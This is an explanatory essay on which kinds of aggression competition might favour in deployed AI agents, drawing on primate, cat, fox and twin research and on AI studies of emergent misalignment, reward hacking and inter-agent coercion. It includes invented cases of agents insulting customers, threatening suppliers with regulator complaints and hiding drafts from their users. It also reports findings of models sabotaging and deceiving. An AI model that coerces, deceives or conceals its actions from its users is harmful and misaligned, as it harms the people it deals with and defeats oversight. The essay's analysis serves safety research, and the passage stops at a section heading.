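# Which kinds of aggression competition would favor in deployed AI agents

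## Reactive and proactive aggression, and what the words mean for software

Psychologists and biologists commonly divide aggression into two kinds. Reactive aggression is harm or threat in direct response to provocation or frustration, with little regard for what it gains, such as a bar fight over a spilled drink. Proactive aggression is harm or threat that someone plans as a means to a goal and abandons when it is no longer worthwhile, as when two people spend a week preparing to rob a jeweller.

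AI agents can behave in ways that fit the same division. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and tools such as email, code or payments to work toward a goal over many steps. An agent that insults a user for correcting its arithmetic resembles the man in the bar. An agent that threatens to report a supplier to a regulator unless the supplier lowers its price resembles the robbers.

The Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham used the division to explain why people are mild in daily life and yet kill each other at high rates. Wrangham (2018) argues in *Two types of aggression in human evolution* that humans have a low propensity for reactive aggression compared with chimpanzees, and a high propensity for proactive aggression compared with many primates. In his account, our ancestors lost much of their reactive aggression without anyone breeding them for it, a process he calls self-domestication.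 Wrangham (2019) acknowledges in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that nobody knows whether or how that loss is related to proactive aggression.

Competing companies and armed forces now decide which AI agents to keep, copy and discard. An agent that insults customers loses its owner business, while one whose threats win cheaper contracts may earn its owner money. If competition works this way, deployed agents could become polite but ready to use planned coercion, which is roughly the combination Wrangham describes in humans. No known study measures selection on both kinds of aggression in deployed agents, so any answer must be inferred from separate findings on animals, people and AI systems.

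### What separates the two kinds

*Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, a review of the biology of proactive aggression, defines aggression as noxious behavior that uses verbal or physical force to "injure, coerce, or express anger". Some harmful acts are not aggressive. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, a study of expert opinion, counts robbery as an aggressive offense and fraud as a non-aggressive one, although both take the victim's money.

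Four features tell the two kinds apart.

| Feature | Reactive aggression | Proactive aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A provocation, a frustration or a perceived threat | A chance to gain something |
| Delay | Short: the act follows at once | As long as the preparation takes |
| Goal | To hit back at the source of the provocation, or to make it stop | A resource, a position or a concession |
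| Sensitivity to payoff | Low: the act happens even where it costs more than it brings | High: the act stops when the gain disappears or the risk rises |

Reactive aggression can be useful even though it has low sensitivity to payoff. In *The evolution of human aggression*, Wrangham told Abraham that it tends to be defensive and serves to stop a competitor from taking a resource or challenging for status. An animal that lashes out without weighing the consequences may still do well on average, because rivals learn to leave it alone. The table describes the single act, not whether the tendency behind it benefits the animal over a lifetime.

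Chimpanzees show how strongly proactive aggression can depend on the odds. In the Harvard Gazette interview *How violence pointed to virtue*, Wrangham said that researchers had documented more than 60 chimpanzees killed by other chimpanzees, and that the attackers had never been hurt. They attack when they greatly outnumber the victim, for instance five against one, so that four can each hold a limb. Wrangham expects no such violence between evenly matched groups, so an observer who watched only those groups would see peaceful animals. A safety test could similarly miss an AI agent's tendency to threaten people if it never gives the agent a chance to do so with little effort or risk.

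The outward act often doesn't show whether aggression is reactive or proactive. Psychologists use a questionnaire with 11 items on reactive aggression and 12 on proactive aggression, and *The Effect of Childhood Poly-Victimization on Adulthood Aggression* quotes one of each. Both are about yelling at people, either "when they annoyed you" (reactive) or "so they would do things for you" (proactive).

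Many human acts are also partly reactive and partly proactive. According to *Measuring proactive-instrumental aggression in adolescents and young adults*, the two forms rarely occur independently, and researchers dispute how sharp the division is. Some instruments therefore use grades. In a scheme by the psychologist Cornell, which *Moral cognition, the missing link between psychotic symptoms and acts of violence* applies to forensic patients, a score of 1 means clearly reactive and 4 means clearly instrumental, with goal setting and planning. A score of 2 means mainly reactive with some instrumental qualities, and 3 means mainly instrumental with some reactive qualities. The Nisonger Center's *ASHARP Instructions* (2021), for a scale that rates hostile behavior in adults, include one rating for how severe or frequent a behavior is and another for how far it depends on provocation. Separating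 severity from type is useful for software too, since a politely worded threat can be proactive and a long string of insults can be reactive.

### A behavioral test that assumes no anger

People describe human aggression largely in terms of feeling, calling reactive aggression "hot" and proactive aggression "cold". Whether an AI model has anything like anger is an open question, so a definition that depended on the answer would be of little use. We can classify aggression by behavior instead. The psychologist who scored the forensic patients relied on case files, including charge sheets and witness statements. AI agents can leave a fuller record than most offenders do, because every message and tool use can be logged. Three questions cover most of what we can learn from that record.

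1. *Does the act follow a provocation?* Insults, rejected work, a broken agreement and a blocked task all count. If the agent does the same thing to a counterpart who was polite and cooperative, provocation does not explain it.
2. *Does it stop when it no longer pays?* A threat that disappears once the target has nothing to give, or once the agent stands to lose by it, is a means to an end.
3. *Did the agent prepare or conceal it?* Gathering damaging information in advance points to planning, and so does hiding a draft from the agent's own user.

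An investigator can also return a software agent to the moment before the act and run it again with one thing changed, which is impossible with a robber. One set of runs leaves out the insult, and another removes any gain from the threat. Because an agent's output varies from run to run, a single run is weak evidence, and the investigator has to compare how often the act occurs in each set. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study of how well AI agents can sway other agents, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran most of their combinations of models and scenarios 100 times per condition.

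When the answers conflict, the question about payoff should count most. An agent may, as a policy, punish every broken agreement because punishment deters its partners from breaking others, and it would stop if the punishment had no effect. This retaliation is proactive even though it follows a provocation.

Three invented cases show the test at work.

A customer tells a support agent for the third time that a refund is wrong. The agent immediately replies that the customer is too stupid to read an invoice, and closes the ticket. The insult never appears in reruns where the customer stays polite, but it appears as often as before when the agent's instructions say that an insult will end its session and fail the task. These results, along with the lack of any preparation, make this a case of reactive aggression.

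A purchasing agent is negotiating a packaging contract with a supplier who has been courteous throughout. Over two days the agent collects records of the supplier's safety violations, drafts a complaint to a regulator and saves it where its own user will not look. It then tells the supplier that it will send the complaint on Friday unless the supplier cuts its price by 8 percent. In a rerun where the price cannot change, the agent sends no threat. The agent's behavior is both proactive aggression and coercion.

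A carrier cancels a shipment it had confirmed. Within a minute, the logistics agent threatens to post bad reviews on every site it can find unless the carrier restores the booking. The threat follows a provocation, comes fast and shows no preparation, but it carries a demand. In reruns where the carrier has no space left and cannot restore the booking, the agent sends the threat about half the time. On Cornell's scale this would score a 2 or a 3. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a review of impulsive aggression in children and adolescents, warns that aggressive acts can be more complicated than a two-way split implies, and putting this case in one category would lose information.

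Some existing measurements of AI behavior combine aggression with other reactions, so they need care before they count as evidence on either kind. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a behavior in which a model loses its composure when a user insults it or keeps rejecting its work. The model may deprecate itself and give up, or it may mock and insult the user, and only the second response is aggression. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) had models attempt tasks, repeatedly rejected their answers, and scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. The larger model they tested from Google's Gemma family scored 5 or more in over 70 percent of eight-turn conversations. The replies they quote mostly express apology and despair, so that figure does not measure how often the model was hostile toward users.

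Agents can also act out either kind on request. In *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"*, Fu (2026) had one language model play four eight-year-old boys in eight school scenes, for 1,920 runs in all, and had a model score the resulting text without knowing which boy it described. The reactive boy averaged 7.43 out of 10 for retaliation and the proactive boy 0.62, while their dominance scores were close, at 7.15 and 7.52. The scoring model could evidently tell the two profiles apart from the text, and retaliation separated them far better than dominance did. But Fu had written the profiles into the prompts, even telling the proactive boy that hitting back over an accident gains him nothing, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do without such instructions.

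### Coercion, deception, collusion and hard bargaining

Coercion means getting another party to comply by threatening or inflicting harm. It only partly overlaps with proactive aggression. An agent that quietly deletes a rival's files to win a contract is proactively aggressive but not coercive, while a threat made in an unplanned outburst can be coercive without being proactive.

A target can be coerced even if it cannot suffer. Smith and colleagues point out that AI agents depend on things that another agent can put at risk, such as tools, completed tasks and performance scores. They separate coercion from persuasion, which works through arguments and framings, and from deception, which works by planting false beliefs. A supplier who lowers a price because an agent invented a competing offer has been deceived. If the agent threatens to publish documents that do not exist, the act is both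 deception and coercion and should be counted as both.

Their results show why studies should measure these tactics separately. In three of their environments, one agent sought an overseer agent's approval for a request that deserved rejection. In runs where the agent used the tactic it was told to use, deception raised the approval rate by about 36 percentage points, persuasion by 18 and coercion by 15. Across all runs where the agent was told to use the tactic, whether or not it did, coercion added only about 6 points, while deception still added 31. A single figure for "manipulation" would mostly reflect deception. The researchers told the agents which tactic to use, so the experiment measured the agents' ability to use it, not their inclination.

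*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Its example is the German retail gasoline market, where stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two sellers. Drivers paid more, but a higher price is not a threat. Price-fixing becomes coercion when one seller threatens to ruin another for leaving the arrangement.

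The hardest line to draw is between coercion and hard bargaining. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between AI agents, labels a message as threatening only if the agent states or implies bad consequences if its partner does not comply, uses punitive or pressing language, and aims the pressure at the partner's behavior. Firm preferences, plain refusals and neutral warnings do not count. In the study's resource game, taking too much cancels the round for both sides. An agent that explains this rule is giving a warning, but it makes a threat if it vows to take everything unless its partner gives up an item.

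One awkward case under these rules is "Lower your price or I will buy elsewhere," which names a bad consequence but is ordinary commerce. One way to settle it is to compare where the consequence would leave the supplier with where it would be if the two parties had never met. A supplier that loses a sale is back where it started, but one that faces a regulator's inquiry or many bad reviews is worse off. The comparison gets harder when one buyer takes most of a supplier's output and the supplier has built its business around that buyer.

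### Agents, deployment and what selection needs

The model inside an agent is a trained program that produces text. A developer adds instructions, tools, often memory, and software that feeds the result of each action back to the model so it can choose the next one. Two companies can run the same model with different instructions and get agents that behave quite differently. Deployment means putting an agent to work on real tasks, with real accounts and people, rather than testing it. Hammond and colleagues report that by early 2025, groups of advanced agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle, though such uses were still relatively rare.

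A selection pressure is anything that makes agents with some traits more likely to be kept, copied or used than agents without them. Such a pressure can change a whole population over time only if three conditions hold. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, observe that Darwin's logic seems to apply to any system that meets these conditions, living or not. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI agents.

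*Variation.* Agents have to differ in the trait. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous one telling its agent not to get caught breaking it.

Inheritance requires that later agents resemble the earlier ones they derive from. Software agents can inherit traits through copied model files, reused instructions, or training on an earlier model's output.

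*Unequal copying.* Some variants have to leave more successors than others, for instance because customers renew them or because rival firms imitate them.

When all three hold, a small advantage can greatly change the population over time. Suppose a share *q* of deployed agents makes planned threats, and each of these agents leaves *w* successors per round for every one that an ordinary agent leaves. Their share in the next round is then *qw* / (*qw* + 1 − *q*). If *q* starts at 5 percent and *w* is 1.1, a 10 percent advantage, threatening agents make up half the population after 31 rounds. If developers rebuild every agent from scratch each round and none of its conduct carries over, the advantage never accumulates, however profitable the threats were.

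Whether AI development meets the conditions is in dispute, and inheritance in software certainly has features that biological inheritance lacks. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a population whose members pass on fixed behavior with one whose members also learn and pass on what they learned. In the paper's model, the population with fixed behavior can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best-suited behavior is rare at the start, since selection can only spread behavior that already exists. Inherited learning removes that delay. For planned threats, this would mean that no developer needs to build a threatening agent first. It could be enough for an agent to discover while working that a threat works, and for its successors to inherit its memory or train on its records.

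## How closely the two kinds of aggression are linked

Selection on one trait often changes other traits that share some of its causes. Biologists call this a correlated response, and fox breeders who selected only for tameness reported several. If reactive and proactive aggression share most of their causes, competition that removes insulting agents would also reduce planned coercion. If they share few causes, that competition would leave planned coercion unchanged, and even a small reward for it could make it spread. Wrangham argues that in humans, reactive aggression fell while proactive aggression stayed high, which could happen only if the two were loosely linked.

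### Rage and predation in cats

The best evidence for two distinct kinds of aggression comes from experiments that electrically stimulate a cat's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and responses to threat. Siegel and Victoroff (2009) describe the results in *Understanding human aggression*. Stimulating the medial (inner) part produces defensive rage. The cat hisses, flattens its ears and strikes with a paw, and its heart rate and blood pressure rise. Stimulating the lateral (outer) part produces a predatory attack, in which the cat stalks an anesthetized rat and bites the back of its neck until the current stops. During this attack the cat shows almost no bodily arousal apart from slightly widened pupils. The two circuits also use different parts of the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps organize defensive behavior.

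The medial and lateral areas inhibit each other through GABA, a chemical that makes nerve cells less active. Han, Shaikh and Siegel (1996), in *Medial amygdaloid suppression of predatory attack behavior in the cat*, tested this inhibition in one direction. They triggered predatory attacks from the lateral hypothalamus, then suppressed them by stimulating the medial amygdala at the same time. Injecting the lateral site with a drug that blocks GABA receptors eliminated the suppression. A drug that imitates GABA suppressed the attacks without amygdala stimulation. Mice have a similar arrangement. According to *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, activating GABA-releasing cells in the lateral hypothalamus drives mice to attack prey, and these cells promote hunting partly by suppressing defensive responses.

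Mutual inhibition helps determine which attack an animal makes at a given moment, but selection depends on whether the individuals most prone to rage are also the ones most prone to planned attack. Brain chemistry gives reasons to expect both positive and negative links between the two tendencies. Siegel and Victoroff report that dopamine and norepinephrine strengthen both rage and predatory attack, so a lineage with more of either chemical could become more prone to both kinds of aggression. Substance P, which some cells in the medial amygdala release, strengthens rage but weakens predatory attack.

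Hunting may be a poor model of human proactive aggression, because cats bite rats to eat them, whereas people rob and kill members of their own species. *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* (Haller, 2018) reviews experiments on rats, which usually rely on the medial hypothalamus when they fight an intruder. When researchers kept the rats' stress hormones chronically low, the rats attacked the intruder's head, throat and belly without the usual warning signals, and the supposedly predatory lateral area became strongly active. Haller proposes that this violence combines the circuits for rivalry and for hunting, even though they are anatomically distinct.

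Attacks triggered by stimulation also depend partly on circumstances, even though they look the most automatic. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* notes that a mouse stimulated while alone in its cage only moves around slightly more. It attacks when an opponent is present, but often stops if the opponent's back is against a wall.

### Human brains and hormones

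Human studies find that the two kinds of aggression are partly separate. *The dark sides of the brain* (Dugré, Hopfer and Winters, 2025) pooled 67 brain-imaging studies that had also measured participants' aggression with questionnaires or interviews. Both kinds of aggression were associated with differences in the amygdala. Reactive aggression was also associated with differences in the periaqueductal gray and the posterior insula, which are involved in responses to threat. Proactive aggression was associated with differences in the septal area, which has a role in learning from rewards.

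This resembles the division in cats, but the evidence for part of the resemblance is fragile. Dugré and colleagues calculated how many unpublished studies with no effect would erase each result. Four would be enough for the periaqueductal gray, compared with 77 for the septal area and at least 187 for the amygdala. The amygdala, which both kinds of aggression share, is therefore the most robust finding. The analysis also combined increases and decreases in brain activity, so it shows where activity differed but not whether it rose or fell.

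*Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* describes an early study in which Adrian Raine and colleagues compared people who had killed in an emotional state, people who had planned their killings, and healthy volunteers. Both groups of murderers had raised activity in regions beneath the cortex on the right side of the brain, but only the emotional killers also had reduced activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps restrain impulses. One reading is that both groups had a similar drive toward aggression and differed in how well they controlled it.

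If that reading is right, selection that weakens the drive should lower both kinds of aggression, while selection that strengthens control should lower reactive aggression but could raise proactive aggression, because a planned attack takes patience. *Honor in the Wild*, drawing on Wrangham, attributes both trends in human evolution to growing self-control. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent to stay calm under insult could be weakening its drive or strengthening its control.

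Physical measurements also separate the two kinds imperfectly. In the 74 studies that *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* covers, the most consistent physical correlate of proactive aggression was a low resting heart rate. One study of Chinese children linked a low resting heart rate to both kinds, but only the link with proactive aggression remained when the researchers controlled for the other kind. Testosterone is more closely linked to reactive aggression. In an experiment where men could take points from an opponent, rising testosterone correlated with reactive but not proactive aggression. Cortisol, a stress hormone, had no consistent relationship with proactive aggression, which counts against the idea that proactively aggressive people simply have a weak hormonal response to stress.

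### The case against the division

In 2001 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued that researchers should stop dividing human aggression into hostile and instrumental kinds, which correspond roughly to reactive and proactive. They wrote that the division "has outlived its usefulness" for humans, though they accepted that it captures important features of aggression in other animals.

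One of their objections is that the division confuses why a person acts with whether the act is automatic or controlled. It treats angry acts as impulsive and acts done for gain as deliberate, but an angry person may spend months planning revenge. Dugré and colleagues raise the same problem with retaliation that comes days or weeks after a provocation, when the anger has faded.

Their other objection is that a single act can have several motives. Siegel and Victoroff give the example of gang fights, which involve both planning and strong emotion. They also describe a study of 73 children and adolescents with histories of aggression, in which a ten-item questionnaire identified a mainly reactive group and a mixed group, but no purely predatory group. They still keep the two categories as a useful simplification.

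Two categories may also be too few. *Maladaptive Aggression* describes a proposal to split reactive aggression into responses to internal frustration and responses to provocation by others. An AI agent might similarly react badly to a tool that keeps failing but not to an insult, or the reverse. If customers complained about only one of these reactions, they would select against only that one.

The objections are strong against classifying every act as either proactive or reactive, but weaker against the view that each person has some degree of both tendencies. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* reports that this second view is now favored, and selection acts on tendencies. Even if every robbery were purely proactive and every bar fight purely reactive, the same people might commit both. Mixed acts still complicate measurement, because one incident can raise a person's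 score on both scales.

### How strongly the scores correlate

One common questionnaire asks teachers to rate children's behavior as never, sometimes or often true. Its proactive items cover getting others to gang up on a child, threatening and bullying, and using physical force to dominate. Its reactive items cover overreacting angrily to accidents, blaming others in fights, and striking back when teased. *Heterogeneity in the development of proactive and reactive aggression in childhood* (Paquin, Lacourse and colleagues, 2017) added a fourth reactive item, responding aggressively when contradicted. When the same teacher rated children on both scales in the same year, the correlation between the two scores was 0.56 to 0.62, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

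Other studies have found similar or higher figures. Dugré and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.64, and *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* mentions a study of North American males that found a correlation of 0.79. A correlation of 0.64 means that differences in one score account for about 41 percent of the variation in the other.

These correlations could be too low or too high. Random error in a questionnaire weakens correlations, and the proactive scale in the Quebec data was the noisier of the two. A standard correction would raise a correlation of 0.60 to roughly 0.75. But a teacher who dislikes a child may rate that child badly on everything, which would inflate the correlation.

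Ratings by different teachers avoid that last problem, and the children in the study by Paquin and colleagues changed teachers each year. Their proactive scores at age seven correlated at 0.38 with their proactive scores at six and at 0.37 with their reactive scores at six. Lashing out at six thus predicted bullying at seven almost as well as earlier bullying did. The two scales differed more in how well they predicted reactive scores at seven, which correlated at 0.45 with earlier reactive scores but only 0.28 with earlier proactive ones.

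### The Quebec twins

Two behaviors can be correlated without sharing inherited causes, and shared inherited causes are what matter for evolution. Twin studies can estimate them. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's reactive aggression score predicts the other's proactive aggression score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably affect both kinds of aggression.

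Paquin and colleagues applied this reasoning to 223 identical and 332 fraternal twin pairs, whom teachers rated for aggression at ages 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12. They fitted a line to the scores over time to estimate a starting level and a rate of change for each kind of aggression. They then divided the differences between children into parts due to genes, to the environment that twins share, and to experiences unique to each child.

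The same genetic factors explained about 64 percent of the variation in starting levels for both kinds of aggression. Another genetic factor explained a further 17 percent for reactive aggression alone, though this result was statistically weak. Shared environment, which includes upbringing, explained 21 percent of the variation in proactive aggression and less than 4 percent in reactive aggression. Family influences might include parents' approval of aggression as a way to get things, but the study didn't measure these influences directly.

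The model could detect separate genetic influences only for reactive aggression because it entered proactive aggression first. Its first genetic factor therefore absorbed all the genetic variation in starting levels of proactive aggression, and any genetic influence specific to reactive aggression had to appear in a separate factor. The order does not affect the genetic correlation between the two, which is about 0.89 based on the published percentages. If reactive aggression were entered first, the same correlation would leave about 13 percent of the variation in proactive aggression with a separate genetic cause.

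A further set of genes, unrelated to the starting levels, explained 43 percent of the variation in how proactive aggression changed with age and 13 percent of the variation in how reactive aggression did. The twin results show that both kinds of aggression share this genetic influence, although *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* describes it as unique to proactive aggression. Separate features of the shared environment explained another 26 percent of the variation in how reactive aggression changed.

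An earlier analysis of twins at age six found a similar genetic correlation, about 0.87. Paquin and colleagues report that both kinds' overlap with physical aggression accounted for all of it. The shared genes may therefore affect how readily a child hits people, whatever the reason for hitting. Software agents don't hit people, so they might have no counterpart to this source of correlation.

The estimates also depend on who does the rating. In a Californian twin study, genes explained 45 percent of the variation in proactive aggression when teachers rated the children and 32 percent when parents did. When the children rated themselves, genes explained 50 percent of the variation among boys and none among girls. The Quebec study used only teachers' ratings, and its researchers call for replication in larger samples. It supports a substantial genetic overlap more strongly than it supports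 any exact figure.

### Predicting a correlated response

The multivariate breeder's equation, which the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande introduced in 1979, predicts how selection on several traits changes a population:

Δ**z** = **Gβ**

Δ**z** is the change in each trait's average over one generation. **β**, the selection gradient, measures the strength of selection on each trait by how steeply reproductive success rises or falls with that trait when the others stay the same. **G** is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A variance measures how much individuals differ in a trait for inherited reasons, and a covariance measures how much the inherited parts of two traits rise and fall together.

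For reactive aggression (*r*) and proactive aggression (*p*), the equation becomes:

Δzᵣ = Gᵣᵣβᵣ + Gᵣₚβₚ

Δzₚ = Gᵣₚβᵣ + Gₚₚβₚ

Gᵣᵣ and Gₚₚ are the genetic variances of the two traits, and Gᵣₚ is their covariance. Each trait therefore changes partly through selection on itself and partly through selection on the other trait.

This example uses hypothetical numbers. If the genetic variance is 0.5 for each kind of aggression and the covariance is 0.35, the genetic correlation is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. If the traits are measured in standard deviations, a selection strength of −0.4 on reactive aggression means that an individual one standard deviation above average in that trait would leave about 40 percent fewer offspring than average.

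| Covariance | Selection on reactive | Selection on proactive | Change in reactive | Change in proactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| 0.35 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

With a covariance of 0.35, selection against reactive aggression alone lowers proactive aggression by 0.14 (0.35 × −0.4 = −0.14). Proactive aggression rises only if selection for it more than offsets this drop, which requires 0.5βₚ > 0.14, or βₚ > 0.28. With no covariance, any selection for proactive aggression raises it.

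In this example, the population becomes less reactive and more proactive only when selection for proactive aggression (βₚ) is between 0.28 and about 0.57. Below that range, both kinds of aggression fall. Above it, both rise, because the covariance increases reactive aggression despite the selection against it.

With a tighter link, such as the twins' genetic correlation of 0.89, the range narrows to about 0.36 to 0.45 if the other numbers stay the same. The combination Wrangham describes is still possible, but it requires a closer balance between the two pressures. But the equation predicts only one generation of change, and the variances and covariance can change over longer periods. Comparisons between ape species are a better guide to what evolution can do over those periods, and some forms of aggression seem to vary separately across those species.

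### What would replace G in a language model

AI models have no genes, so applying the equation to them requires a substitute for **G**. The right substitute depends on how selection happens.

When companies choose among finished agents and copy the winners, what matters is how the two kinds of aggression covary across the available agents. A researcher could measure this by exposing many agents to the same provocations, giving them the same opportunities to profit from threats, and checking whether the agents that retaliate most also threaten most. Copying would preserve almost all of the differences in aggression between agents.

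When developers retrain a model, the link lies inside the model. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Suppose zᵣ and zₚ are the model's scores for reactive and proactive aggression. The gradient ∇zᵣ lists how much the reactive score would change if each weight increased slightly, and ∇zₚ does the same for the proactive score. If a small training step moves the weights along βᵣ∇zᵣ + βₚ∇zₚ, the scores change by approximately

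Δ**z** = η**Kβ**

where η is the size of the step. Each entry in **K** comes from multiplying two gradients together, weight by weight, and adding up the results. **K** then does the work of **G**. Its off-diagonal entry is positive if the weight changes that reduce outbursts also reduce planned threats, and zero if they have no effect on threats. It is negative if they make threats more likely.

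This analogy is mathematical and doesn't show what value the entry has. **K** may also change over the many steps of real training. No known study has measured **K** for the two kinds of aggression, but experiments with other bad behavior show that training on one fault can affect many others.

### When one fault spreads to others

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for AI domination of humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this spread from a narrow fault to wider misconduct "emergent misalignment."

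The wider misconduct did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code. In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues reported this misconduct in several models, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

Training can break the link. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned if its training penalizes changes in its behavior elsewhere. Without that penalty, models tended toward the general solution, which was more stable and fitted the training data more efficiently. In terms of the breeder's equation, faults are strongly linked by default, but a developer can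 select against the side effect. The same technique could presumably remove a fault in one area while leaving everything else unchanged, including any tendency to make profitable threats.

Faults may spread through personas, which are consistent characters that a model can take on, such as a helpful assistant or a villain. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI models' internal activity before and after harmful training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was strongly active in misaligned models. Increasing its activity produced misaligned answers, and reducing it suppressed them. If training on insecure code strengthens such a persona, the model may also show other behavior typical of it.

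Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, developed a way to find the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. They instructed a model to display the trait and, separately, to do the opposite, then took the average difference in its activity. Pushing the activity along this direction made the trait stronger. Shifts along it during training also predicted how strongly the model would later show the trait.

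None of this work separates hostile from calculating conduct. Chen and colleagues defined their "evil" trait to include both malice and manipulation, so the direction they found for it could reflect either or both. The eight questions that Betley and colleagues used neither insulted the model nor gave it anything to gain by threatening someone, so a bad answer is evidence of general misconduct, not of reactive or proactive aggression in particular.

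Researchers could use existing methods to test whether the two kinds of aggression are separate. They could extract one direction for retaliation and another for planned threats, then check whether moving a model along the first changes its score on the second. A more direct experiment would be to train a model not to retaliate against insults, then count how often it makes threats in negotiations where threats give it an advantage. If it made fewer threats than before, that would support a positive link. If it made as many or more, polite behavior would be a poor sign of safety.

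An experiment at Anthropic gives some reason to expect that the two kinds of aggression are only partly linked. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments where it learned to cheat on its tasks. The model then also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. The difference was between settings rather than kinds of aggression, but the two distinctions may overlap in practice. Customers mostly encounter insults in conversation, while gathering damaging records and timing a threat takes tools and several steps. A developer who trains only against the rudeness that customers report could leave that planning largely unchanged.

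## What breeding for tameness changed in foxes, rats and dogs

Animal breeders have selected directly against hostile reactions to people, and this selection has changed other traits too. The best-known case is a fox experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk, Siberia, in 1959, and that his colleague Lyudmila Trut ran for decades. Domestication is change, usually toward tameness, in a lineage whose reproduction people control, and Belyaev wanted to reproduce its first stage. He suspected that the first people to domesticate animals had mainly kept the calm ones, and that many other features of domestic animals followed as correlated responses.

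### The fox experiment

Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that most came from a commercial fur farm in Estonia and were already tamer than wild foxes. The staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would have to be inherited.

Experimenters tested each fox pup every month from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old. An experimenter offered the pup food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it, first in a cage and then in an enclosure where it could approach either the person or other pups. At sexual maturity, the experimenters assigned each fox to a class based on its tameness.

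| Class | Reaction to the experimenter |
|---|---|
| III | Flees, or bites when stroked or handled |
| II | Accepts petting and handling but shows no friendliness |
| I | Wags its tail and whines |
| IE ("elite") | Seeks contact, whimpers for attention, sniffs and licks |

In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut recalls that in the early years she wore gloves two inches thick, opened each cage and put a stick inside. Most foxes were extremely aggressive and others cowered at the back, but a few watched calmly, and she bred from those. The elite class first appeared in the sixth generation, at 2 percent of the selected foxes. It reached 18 percent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. In 2017, after 58 generations, it was still about 70 percent.

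Strict selection helps explain the speed. The team typically bred from no more than 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females. By crossing foxes with different temperaments and swapping newborns and embryos between mothers, it also estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against an experimenter. For a single trait, the breeder's equation can be written as

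R = h²S

where R is the change in the average per generation, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5 percent of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20 percent of females about 1.40, so S is about 1.73. With h² at 0.35, tameness would rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Ten generations could move the average by several standard deviations, even if the heritable variation shrank along the way.

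The team compared the tame foxes with unselected farm foxes and with a third line that it bred for aggression toward people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids (stress hormones) was slightly more than half that of the unselected foxes. After 28 to 30 generations, it had halved again.

Trut tested whether the behavior was inherited by moving embryos between tame and aggressive mothers about a week into pregnancy. She used coat color to tell the pups apart after birth. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive female growled at her tame foster pups when they ran to greet people, and threw them back into the nest.

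The fox results concern more than aggression, because the experiment selected for low fear and high friendliness as well as for low reactive aggression toward people. Class III included both foxes that fled and foxes that bit. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, describes two stages of selection, in which the breeders first removed fearful and aggressive animals and then chose the friendliest of the rest.

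### The matching rats

In the 1970s, researchers at the same institute began a similar experiment with wild gray rats, breeding one line for tameness and another for aggression toward people. They scored each rat's response to a gloved hand from −4, the most hostile, to +4, the most tolerant. After about 70 generations, the tame line averaged about +3.1 and the aggressive line −3.3. Wistar laboratory rats, which nobody had bred for their scores on this test, averaged +1.4.

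*Phenotypic differences in behavior, physiology and neurochemistry* reports that the difference between the lines persisted when females of one line raised the other line's pups, so maternal care after birth did not cause it. Both lines have continued for more than 90 generations, according to *Differentially Expressed Genes and Molecular Susceptibility to Human Age-Related Diseases*.

### The dispute over ears, tails and coats

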